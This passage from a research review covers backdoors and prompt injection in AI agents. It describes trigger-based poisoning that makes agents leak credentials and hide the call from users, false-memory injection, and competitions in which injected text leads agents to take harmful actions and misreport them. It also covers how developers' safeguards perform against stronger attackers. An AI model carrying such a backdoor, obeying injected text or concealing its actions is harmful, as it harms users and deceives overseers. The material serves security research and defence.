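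Both papers showed that backdoors in agents can be triggered through the user's message or through the environment, but their models date from 2023 and were poor agents. Yang and colleagues' clean model completed only 11% of its operating-system tasks. Attack success rates on such models are weak evidence about agents that can work through a day-long software project.

### Newer models and other routes into the agent

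In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven earlier attacks, including BadAgent, in one test setup with newer models. They built four kinds of agent, for answering questions, writing code, using the web and driving a simulated car. They grouped the attacks by whether the trigger enters the agent's planning, memory or tools.

For most model families, attacks through memory had the highest success rate. For OpenAI's GPT models, the average success rate over the question, code and driving tasks was 78% for memory, 60% for tools and 44% for planning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were 55%, 23% and 10%. The paper's table shows that the GPT figures are average success rates, although its abstract presents them as measures of "trigger persistence", which suggests how long a trigger stays active.

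BackdoorAgent adds evidence that a better model is not necessarily safer. GPT-5 mini had the highest clean accuracy of the five commercial models on the code task, 82%, yet the three memory attacks succeeded against it in 59% to 91% of tests. An attack can also succeed with little effect on the agent's normal work. One memory attack on a code agent succeeded 88% of the time, while the agent's accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%.

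The averages are less useful for comparing trigger positions, because none of the three groups corresponds to the user's message and each combines attacks with very different success rates. When GPT-4o mini wrote code, one of the two tool attacks succeeded in 87% of tests and the other in 4%. In the web task, which the averages leave out, a planning attack succeeded in 97% of tests against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in none against GPT-4o mini, although Claude had resisted planning attacks best in the other tasks.

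In this setup, BadAgent succeeded in only 7% to 27% of tests. This does not contradict the original result, which Wang and colleagues obtained by retraining their models on poisoned data. Feng and colleagues applied every attack by altering the output of one component as the agent ran, so their low scores do not apply to agents whose parameters an attacker has changed.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, retrained their models and put the triggers in web pages and tool results. A small number of poisoned examples was enough to make the agents leak confidential user information with over 80% success. The agents used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and worked on customer-service and web-navigation tasks, which take many more steps than buying a pair of shoes.

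The same experiments show that a backdoor can also enter a model through the environment. To save money, developers often have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks and then train a cheaper "student" model on the records. If the teacher visits a page that contains both an injected instruction and a trigger, and obeys the instruction, its wrong action enters the training data next to the trigger. The student learns to connect the two, and the trigger can later set off the action in the student.

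Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. In their tests, it affected 200 of about 4,000 customer-service examples and 1,242 of about 54,000 web examples. The attacker needs no access to the dataset, but the teacher must visit the page and follow the injected instructions. They set how often the teacher encountered compromised content, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen on the open web.

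A backdoor can also require triggers in both the request and the web pages. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in shopping agents that activated only after a rare phrase in the request was followed by particular content on successive pages, in the right order. It succeeded in nearly 100% of tests and almost never activated on an incomplete sequence. Testers who varied only the request or only the pages would probably miss such a backdoor.

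### The date, the user's location and the user's language

A poisoned model can also wait for a detail that the deployer's own software adds, such as the date or the user's location.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the year in the system prompt as the trigger. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on pairs of conversations about software tasks. The conversations in each pair were identical except that the poisoned one had a later year and one extra tool call, which sent the user's credentials to an outside address. They then tested the agents on 1,000 new requests, once with the trigger year and once with an earlier year. The agents made the malicious call in 99.6% to 99.9% of the triggered cases and 0% to 0.6% of the others.

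The agents also concealed the call from the user. When the models always chose the most probable token, none of their replies mentioned it. The unmodified model, shown the same call in its history, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. The training had not explicitly rewarded silence, but each poisoned conversation kept the reply from its clean copy, so the models had learned from replies that described only the legitimate work.

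These rates are higher than those for Yang and colleagues' search-result trigger, but the difference is weak evidence that a date is easier to learn than a brand, because Pallakonda and colleagues used newer models and thousands of poisoned examples instead of 50. They also trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The attack never reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it usually did with about 1,000 or more. The share of the data that was poisoned did not predict success, so adding clean data would not have protected a developer.

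Yang and colleagues reached 100% with 40 examples, so 750 is not a general minimum. The two experiments differ in the model, the training method and the behaviour the model had to learn. A single training run can also be misleading. Near the threshold, Pallakonda and colleagues repeated one setting with four random seeds, which determine chance events in training such as the order of the examples, and the success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. If Yang and colleagues' training in 2024 varied anywhere near as much, some of the differences between the two columns of their results could be due to chance.

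The clean examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 models with a working backdoor also made the malicious call on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of 36 when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. All the evidence comes from one family of models, one trigger and one malicious action.

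Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a wider range of triggers on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Some triggers were details in the system prompt, which gave the user's city and network address. Others were features of the user's message, such as the use of French, Arabic or a very formal style. The researchers paired these triggers with seven harmful actions, including deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The attacks they selected succeeded in about 100% of cases with the trigger and 0% of cases without it.

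This is a better comparison than the shopping experiment in one respect, because the triggers in the system prompt and in the user's message use the same model and the same set of harmful actions. But every rate was close to 100%, so the comparison could hardly reveal a difference between the positions. None of the triggers was on a web page. The French trigger worked under a wider range of training settings than one based on a network address, but the two backdoors also had different actions.

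Some successful backdoors were poorly hidden. In six configurations with aggressive training settings, the attack worked every time, but the agent completed at most 8% of its ordinary tasks, so its users would quickly notice that it was broken.

An attacker can use triggers like these to target everyone who writes in a certain language or from a certain city. A company whose testers all write in English from one office might never see the backdoor activate.

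### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a victim can remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned model. They fine-tuned their poisoned operating-system and shopping agents on clean examples of the same tasks, and the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of tests for every model. It made little difference whether the clean training adjusted the same layers as the poisoning had. One task had its trigger in the user's command and the other on a web page, so both types of backdoor survived.

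The likely reason is that clean examples do not contain the trigger. In Matsuoka's notation, they train the model's behavior when $T=0$ but do little to change it when $T=1$. Boisvert and colleagues found something similar with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to copy. Rewarding agents for completing tasks made them better at ordinary work but did not remove the backdoor.

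Huang and colleagues tried a more deliberate method of removing backdoors unknown to the defender. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The original attack survived in 15 cases and partly survived in 10. In another 19, the original trigger caused the defender's planted action instead of the attacker's. The original attack never survived when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities.

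The second step removed most of the backdoors left after the first. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the researchers trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to point out the known trigger and refuse the harmful action. Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. In models with two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

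These results do not contradict the 90% survival rate in *BadAgent*, because Wang and colleagues used ordinary clean data, whereas Huang and colleagues trained their model on triggers and on how to respond to them. A backdoor's survival therefore seems to depend heavily on the later training data. Huang and colleagues used only one model, and their method might work less well against backdoors designed to survive it than against the ordinary ones they planted.

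### False memories that wait for a related request

Poisoning can also target an assistant's stored memory and leave the model unchanged. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a document or web page could cause an assistant to store a false note about its user, such as an invented preference for a certain brand. The attack begins as an indirect prompt injection, but the user's innocent request in a later session acts as the trigger.

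The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the note, retrieves it in a later session and lets it influence its actions. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these three stages separately. To test the last two, they placed false notes in every model's memory, so that they could include models that seldom stored such notes. The table gives their results for notes meant to change an agent's actions, when later requests were related to the note. The assistant decided what to store, but a separate model chose which notes to retrieve.

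| Model | Stored the false note | Note retrieved later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% |

The last column gives the paper's headline range of 60% to 89%. This is the share of cases in which an agent acted on a note already in its context, although the paper's introduction describes it as the rate of retrieval. For the whole sequence, the success rate on related requests ranged from 3% to 66%. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at the first stage, because it rarely stored such a note. When the researchers supplied one, it acted on it more often than not.

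When the later request was unrelated to the note, the whole attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. This dependence on topic limits the damage but also helps the attack go unnoticed. For example, a false brand preference comes up when the user is shopping, where it looks like helpful personal information.

The first stage depended on more than the model. When a separate program decided what to remember, GPT-5.5 stored the false notes about actions in 47% of cases instead of 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of notes about the user's preferences or the style of conversation, but only 7% of those about actions. The wording of the attack made an even larger difference for some models. GPT-5.4 stored only 3% of the notes about actions when a simpler attack was disguised as a user's review, but 97% when the researchers used their optimised text, so a low rate against a crude attack is poor evidence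 that an assistant is safe.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These results confirm that the weakness exists in real products, but we can't use them to estimate how often a new attack would work, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded. The tests also covered only whether the assistant stored the note, not whether the note took effect in a later session.

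## Public red-teaming competitions: the attacker as user and as author of content

Prompt injection requires no earlier tampering with the agent, so anyone who can write to the agent, or to something it reads, can try it. In a red-teaming competition, the organisers let the public attack a set of agents and pay for successes. Participants adapt their attacks to what they see, which a fixed list of attack texts cannot do. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, argues that this adaptation makes competitions especially useful for testing models that already resist known attacks.

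The security company Gray Swan has run two large competitions of this kind with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The first tested attacks through both the user's message and the environment, and the second tested only attacks through the environment.

### The first competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, competing for $171,800 in prizes. In each scenario, the agent had simulated tools and a set of rules, and the participant had a harmful goal to achieve. Participants did not know which model they faced, but they got immediate feedback and could try again. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, including repeated successes against every model.

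In the user-side scenarios, participants talked to the agent directly. One agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and a rule never to open any record except the current user's. The participant had to obtain another patient's record.

In the environment-side scenarios, the organisers wrote the user's request and the agent's first steps and left a gap in a tool result for the participant to fill. In one, a user asks a calendar assistant to find a sports event for the weekend. The participant wrote the description of one event in the search results and had to use it to get the assistant to delete all the user's appointments for the year.

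| Type of violation | Success, text in the user's message | Success, text in the environment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a goal that conflicts with the rules | 7.0% | no attacks | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

These are success rates per session, and a session can include several attempts. Per attempt, the overall rate was about 3.4% (62,000 out of 1.8 million). A summary by Gray Swan gives rates of 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. These are probably also per-attempt rates, since their range includes 3.4% but not 12.7%.

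Low success rates per attempt did not protect the agents against repeated attempts. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some not in the challenge. With one attempt, the attacks made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the share was close to 100% for most models.

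When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that some submissions counted as successes had satisfied the automated judges without achieving the goal. In one case, the participant had to make an agent speak French against its rules, but only got it to repeat a single French word 100 times.

### Why the two totals are not a matched comparison

Attacks through the environment succeeded almost five times as often as attacks through the user's message. No one attacked through the environment in the conflicting-goals category, but excluding that category would slightly widen the gap, because its user-side success rate was 7.0%, above the user-side average. In each of the other three categories, the environment-side rate was at least three times the user-side rate.

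More seriously, the two rates seem to come from different scenarios. The organisers encouraged participants to use both routes, but each of the five example scenarios in the paper's appendix allows only one. The goals also differ in whether the agent must break an explicit rule. All three user-side examples require this: the clerk must not open other patients' records, a sales agent must not charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin, and a marketing agent must not send spam. Of the two environment-side examples, only the recruitment agent has a rule against what the attacker wants, as it must mark down any CV containing instructions to give it a high score. The calendar assistant has no such rule and may delete events whenever its user explicitly asks.

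The calendar attack has no real user-side equivalent, because a user who wants an empty calendar can ask for one. A malicious user has to get the agent to do something the deployer has forbidden, whereas an attacker who hides text in the environment can often choose an action the agent would readily perform for its user, and only has to make the agent believe the user wants it. This may be why the gap is widest for prohibited actions, although five examples out of 44 scenarios are too few to confirm it.

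Participants also chose their own targets. The prizes rewarded the number and speed of successes, so participants had a reason to concentrate on easy scenarios, which would raise the average for whichever route had more of them. The number of tries per session may also have differed, but that alone could explain the overall gap only if environment-side sessions had more than five times as many independent tries as user-side ones.

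The design also gave each route a different advantage. Malicious users could build up an attack over several messages, while attackers who hid text in content could insert it in only one place. But the organisers had already put that place in a result the agent was about to read. Outside a competition, the attacker would first have to get an agent to open the page.

### The second competition and attacks that the user does not notice

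*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition, held in the last quarter of 2025, in which all the attacks came through the environment. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

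This competition also required attacks to be concealed from the user. Users tend to read only an agent's final reply, and they will probably accept the result if that reply looks normal. If it mentions a suspicious instruction, they may still be able to cancel an order or change a password. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attack has to make the assistant post a one-star review and then tell the user that it posted the five-star one.

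Most scenarios had two checks. A program tested whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7. One of these criteria was always that the reply must not reveal the attack. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Seven of the 41 scenarios checked only the action, so they did not require concealment.

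The second check, on the agent's reply, lowered the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and apparently about 53% of those also passed the second check, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions passed, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its reported rate. These higher figures are the better measure of how often an agent does damage, since the reported rates are closer to how often it does so without telling the user.

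Resisting an attack and revealing it seem to be partly separate abilities. Among the three Claude models, those that took fewer harmful actions also passed the concealment check less often after taking one. This pattern did not hold across other developers' models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack than Nova 1 Premier, but its replies passed the check more often.

Concealment in this sense applies only to the agent's reply. The record of the agent's tool calls still contains the harmful action, and a deployer could search that record automatically. Dziemian and colleagues argue that such records are too long and complex for most users to inspect.

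### What the participants knew that real attackers would not

Unlike someone who hides an instruction on a real web page, participants in the second competition could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and could see which tools the agent had already used. They knew exactly which action they had to cause, down to the details of the tool call. After each attempt they saw the agent's response, as a user would, although they had only the access of someone who writes web pages.

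The organisers also asked model providers to switch off any filters they normally run alongside their models. Most of the models ran without the extended reasoning they can do before answering. This may have made attacks more likely to succeed. In a set of replayed attacks, 30% succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it, but one model is too little evidence to predict the effect on the others.

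Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. This is reasonable given what the attackers knew, but the rates are averages over all attempts, including those of beginners. A competent attacker would test several texts and use the best one.

The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model, while attacks that had worked against the weakest models seldom worked against the strongest. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks succeeded again when replayed against the model they had originally broken. So an average success rate of 0.5% probably reflects a large majority of texts that almost never work and a few that work about half the time. An attacker who puts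 one of those few on a popular page would succeed far more often than the average suggests.

An attack text may also need little adaptation between scenarios. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Knowing the task in advance is therefore less of an advantage, since an attacker can reuse most of the text and change only the action the agent is told to take.

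### Why the rates of the two competitions cannot be compared

Environment-side attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in the first competition and 3.2% of attempts in the second. Because the units differ, these figures do not show that agents became eight times safer. Participants in the second competition saw the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and they asked for one on only about a quarter of their attempts. The success rate was 12.8% among the attempts they submitted and 3.2% among all attempts.

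The second competition also required concealment in most scenarios, used different tasks and tested newer models. Some of those models may well have been more robust, but the two totals can't show by how much.

Comparisons between models within the second competition are more reliable, because participants did not know the models' names and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. Differences between developers were larger than differences in general ability would predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on graduate-level science questions, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Across all models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and could easily be due to chance.

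Attacks succeeded more often on tool-calling agents (4.8% of attempts) than on computer-operating agents (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%). The organisers had built the coding scenarios from real coding sessions, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. If they are right, the more artificial scenarios overstate the risk somewhat.

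Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of models with downloadable weights, lists the original round in late 2025 and further ones in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bounty for indirect injections against production agents, meaning models together with the software that runs them in real use. This may be the $300,000 challenge that Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced on 20 October 2026. Attacks on complete products could show how much protection comes from the surrounding safeguards, which the late-2025 round left out by design.

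### An earlier benchmark with the opposite result

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already tested both routes in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* and found that attacks through the user's message worked much better. They ran ten agents, for tasks such as e-commerce and investment, with 13 models. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, using the same five templates for both routes, and added the text either to the user's request or to a tool's response. An attack succeeded if the agent used a malicious tool that the attacker had added to its toolbox.

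| | Zhang and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote the attacks** | The researchers, from five templates | Almost 2,000 participants | 464 participants |
| **Unit counted** | Attacked task | Session | Attempt |
| **What counted as success** | The agent used the attacker's tool | The agent broke its rules or did what the attacker wanted | Usually a harmful action that the reply concealed |
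| **Success, text in the user's message** | 72.7% | 5.7% | Not tested |
| **Success, text in the environment** | 27.6% | 27.1% | 3.2% |

The two environment-side rates are both about 27% only by coincidence, since the units, models and attacks all differ. The two routes are more alike within the benchmark than in the first competition, because they share the same templates and definition of success. GPT-4o was the only one of the 13 models on which environment-side attacks did slightly better than attacks through the user's message, at 62.5% against 60.4%.

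These agents completed an average of only 29% of their tasks when nobody was attacking them, which probably widened the gap. An agent has to call a tool before it can read an instruction injected into the tool's response, so one that fails to make the call may never see the attack. Against the four models that completed at least half of their ordinary tasks, attacks succeeded on average 83% of the time through the user's message and 53% through the environment. For the other nine, the averages were 68% and 16%. Poor task performance cannot be the whole explanation, however, because environment-side attacks succeeded 55% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which completed only 8% of its tasks.

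### Why hidden text did better in one test and worse in others

The term "direct" is used for the first route in both the benchmark and the first competition, but the attacker's position differs. In the benchmark, an honest user makes a request and the attacker adds a sentence to it, for example by running a service that writes prompts for other people. The agent then receives the attacker's sentence with the user's authority. In the user-side examples from the first competition, the attacker is the user and wants something the deployer has forbidden.

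These results partly fit the instruction hierarchy, in which the deployer outranks the user and the user outranks a tool result. Under this hierarchy, attack text in the user's message should work well in the benchmark, where the alternative is a tool result with less authority, and badly in the competition, where it conflicts with the deployer's rules. But the hierarchy alone does not explain why text hidden in tool results did better than malicious users in the competition, since tool results rank lowest and should have done worse.

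The gap may be due to the difference in goals described above, since attackers often use hidden text to request actions that the agent would perform for its user anyway. It may also be due to training, because developers have long trained models to refuse harmful requests from users and may have put less effort into teaching them to distrust tool results. Both explanations are inferences, because the competition did not test the cause of the gap.

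The benchmark's refusal rates give the training explanation only mixed support. GPT-4o refused 20.1% of the attacks in the user's message and 6.5% of those in tool responses, as the explanation predicts. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 7.7% of the attacks in the user's message and 25.5% of those in tool responses. On average, the models refused slightly more attacks in tool responses, 8.6% compared with 6.5%. Models from different developers had probably learned different refusal behavior by 2024.

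The tests by Edelman and colleagues point to the goals instead. GPT-5.4 carried out nearly the same share of malicious tasks whether they came from a tool result or from the user, which suggests that the task mattered more than its source. The tests used one set of tasks and a newer model, so the result does not settle what happened in the first competition. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by asking the same agents to perform the same actions through both routes, both when the user is entitled to order them and when the deployer forbids them.

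Yang and colleagues' shopping experiment, in which a planted trigger worked better in the request than in the search results, needs a different explanation. The trigger was an ordinary word or brand that gave no instruction, so the poisoned agent did not have to decide whose instructions to follow, and a model would not normally refuse to buy Adidas sneakers. The instruction hierarchy and refusal training therefore probably made little difference. The result more likely depended on how hard each behaviour was to learn from a few dozen examples. So the higher success of hidden instructions in the first competition is no reason to expect planted triggers to work better on web pages than in requests.

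## Developers' own tests of released agents

The competitions mostly tested models without the external safeguards that companies add to them. Developers can test a model with and without its safeguards. Some publish the results in a system card, a document released with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

Developers replace their models every few months, so results go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two new models on 9 November. Their system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again covers malicious use and prompt injection. System cards from July to September 2026 give detailed results for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but those figures may not hold for later models.

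### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on browser agents had a success rate of 0% across 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's model card gives the same figure, but only for agents running in "auto mode", the company's strongest set of safeguards. In auto mode, probes check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls.

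Without these safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48 of 1,290. The attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios (8.5%). Against the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, with at least one success in 81 scenarios. Both models used extended reasoning, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. With it switched off, 4.30% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 17.8% against Opus 4.8.

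Neither Opus 5 figure applies to every user of Claude Cowork, the product tested. Cowork always runs the probes, so nobody uses it without safeguards. A user who leaves auto mode off has the probes but not the classifier, and Anthropic gives no browser result for that combination.

Even with a result of zero, the true share of vulnerable situations could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence) if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of similar situations. Anthropic selected the scenarios so that the agent always saw the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing.

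### Results for browsers, computer use, coding and tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers several surfaces (the kinds of environment in which an agent works). Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to the public. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Both used extended thinking.

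| Surface and attacker | Opus 5, no probes | Opus 5, safeguards on | Fable 5.1, no probes | Fable 5.1, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Browser**, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| **Computer use**, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| **Coding**, older attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
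| **Coding**, stronger attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |

"Safeguards on" means auto mode for browsers and the probes alone for the other surfaces. Computer use here means operating programs through a graphical interface. The attacker in the computer-use and coding tests is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns to improve its attacks.

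The card has no Shade test for tool-calling agents, but it includes results from a separate benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.0% of the time for tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for computer use, without any safeguards specific to prompt injection. Computer use is the weakest surface in this benchmark, but coding is much weaker than computer use in the Shade tests, so the ranking of surfaces depends on who wrote the attacks.

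Fable 5.1's poor coding results come mainly from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier that looks for risky cybersecurity requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks it faced succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the classifier did not divide the requests at random.

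A comparison of the July and September cards supports Anthropic's explanation. In July, with no fallback to an older model, the older attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. In September, when Opus 4.8 handled 57% of Opus 5's requests, the rate was 2.68%. Claude Sonnet 5, which did not fall back to another model in this test, stayed at about 0.3%. The fallback, a safeguard against malicious users, seems to have made the agent more vulnerable to attacks through its environment. In Gray Swan's benchmark, however, attacks on Fable 5.1 were about equally rare with and without the fallback.

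Older results suggest that Claude has become more resistant to attacks during computer use. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later tests also used 14. If the scenarios were the same, the number in which an attack succeeded without safeguards fell from 11 for Opus 4.6 to 7 for Opus 4.8 and 1 for Opus 5.

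The browser results are harder to compare over time. In late 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. The 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8 does not show that Anthropic's models became less robust, because the company had changed the test between the two results.

### One user who retries and one page that many agents read

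Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from Gray Swan's benchmark, which estimates the chance that at least one of 1, 10 or 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The last column applies this formula to the published rate for one attempt.

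| Model and date of Anthropic's card | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

For Opus 5 in July, 15 independent attempts with a 0.2% chance of success each would give a rate of $1-0.998^{15}$, or about 3.0%, but the published rate is 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The attempts are therefore not independent with equal chances of success. For Fable 5.1, rounding could explain the whole difference, since only 5 of its 7,124 test runs ended in a successful attack.

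The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. If attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time in one of the July benchmark's 28 scenarios and never in the other 27, the average success rate would be 0.2% after one attempt and 2.1% after 15, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. An attacker who has already failed several times is probably in a scenario where further attempts will fail too.

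Measured success rates fall further below the formula's predictions as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. The formula, which treats attempts as independent, would give 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100.

Opus 5's July rates can illustrate the difference between a malicious user who retries an attack and a malicious web page that many agents read. This example assumes the rates apply to both, although Anthropic measured them only for text in the environment. A user who makes 15 attempts at one task has about a 2% chance of success, and nearly all the attempts will appear as failures in one account's log. If 1,000 agents each read the page once, the expected number of successes is $0.002\times1{,}000=2$,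 and the failures are spread over up to 1,000 users' logs.

Two is an average. If the visits were independent, the chance that at least one attack would succeed would be about 86%. But the replayed attacks from the second competition suggest that agents using the same model will often react to the same text in the same way, so a given page might manipulate none of them or hundreds.

### What fixed attack sets miss

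Anthropic warns in both cards that models may do well against a fixed set of known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones.

Gray Swan updates its benchmark after new competitions. It had 1,130 attacks in July and 1,804 in September, across 37 scenarios. With 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although the September test also allowed Opus 5 to fall back to an older model. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol also rose, from 20.0% in Anthropic's July card to 27.0% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

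New models also have an advantage in such a benchmark. Models that were attacked in the competitions usually do worse, because many of the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison, which makes it fairer, but each new model still faces attacks written for other models. Attacks may succeed more often against it once attackers have had time to study it.

The two coding rows in the earlier table show how much a better attacker can raise the success rate. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on a wider range of attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5 and from 9.70% to 86.87% against Fable 5. Opus 5 was therefore more robust than Fable 5 against the older version, but slightly less robust against the new one.

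With the probes on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The probes would therefore stop most single attempts, but not an attacker who could try 200 times unnoticed.

Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for the test, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. These are good reasons not to read 90.93% as a forecast of real attacks. In another respect, the test may be too easy for the models, because an attacker who could train against the latest model might do better. Gray Swan describes the attacker as adaptive, but it trained the older version against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the latest ones.

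The browser test has a similar limitation. In September, Anthropic explained that the attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied to newer models. The lack of successful attacks in auto mode therefore shows that Opus 5 and its safeguards stopped strong attacks written for an older model, but not how they would do against someone who had spent weeks looking for a way past auto mode.

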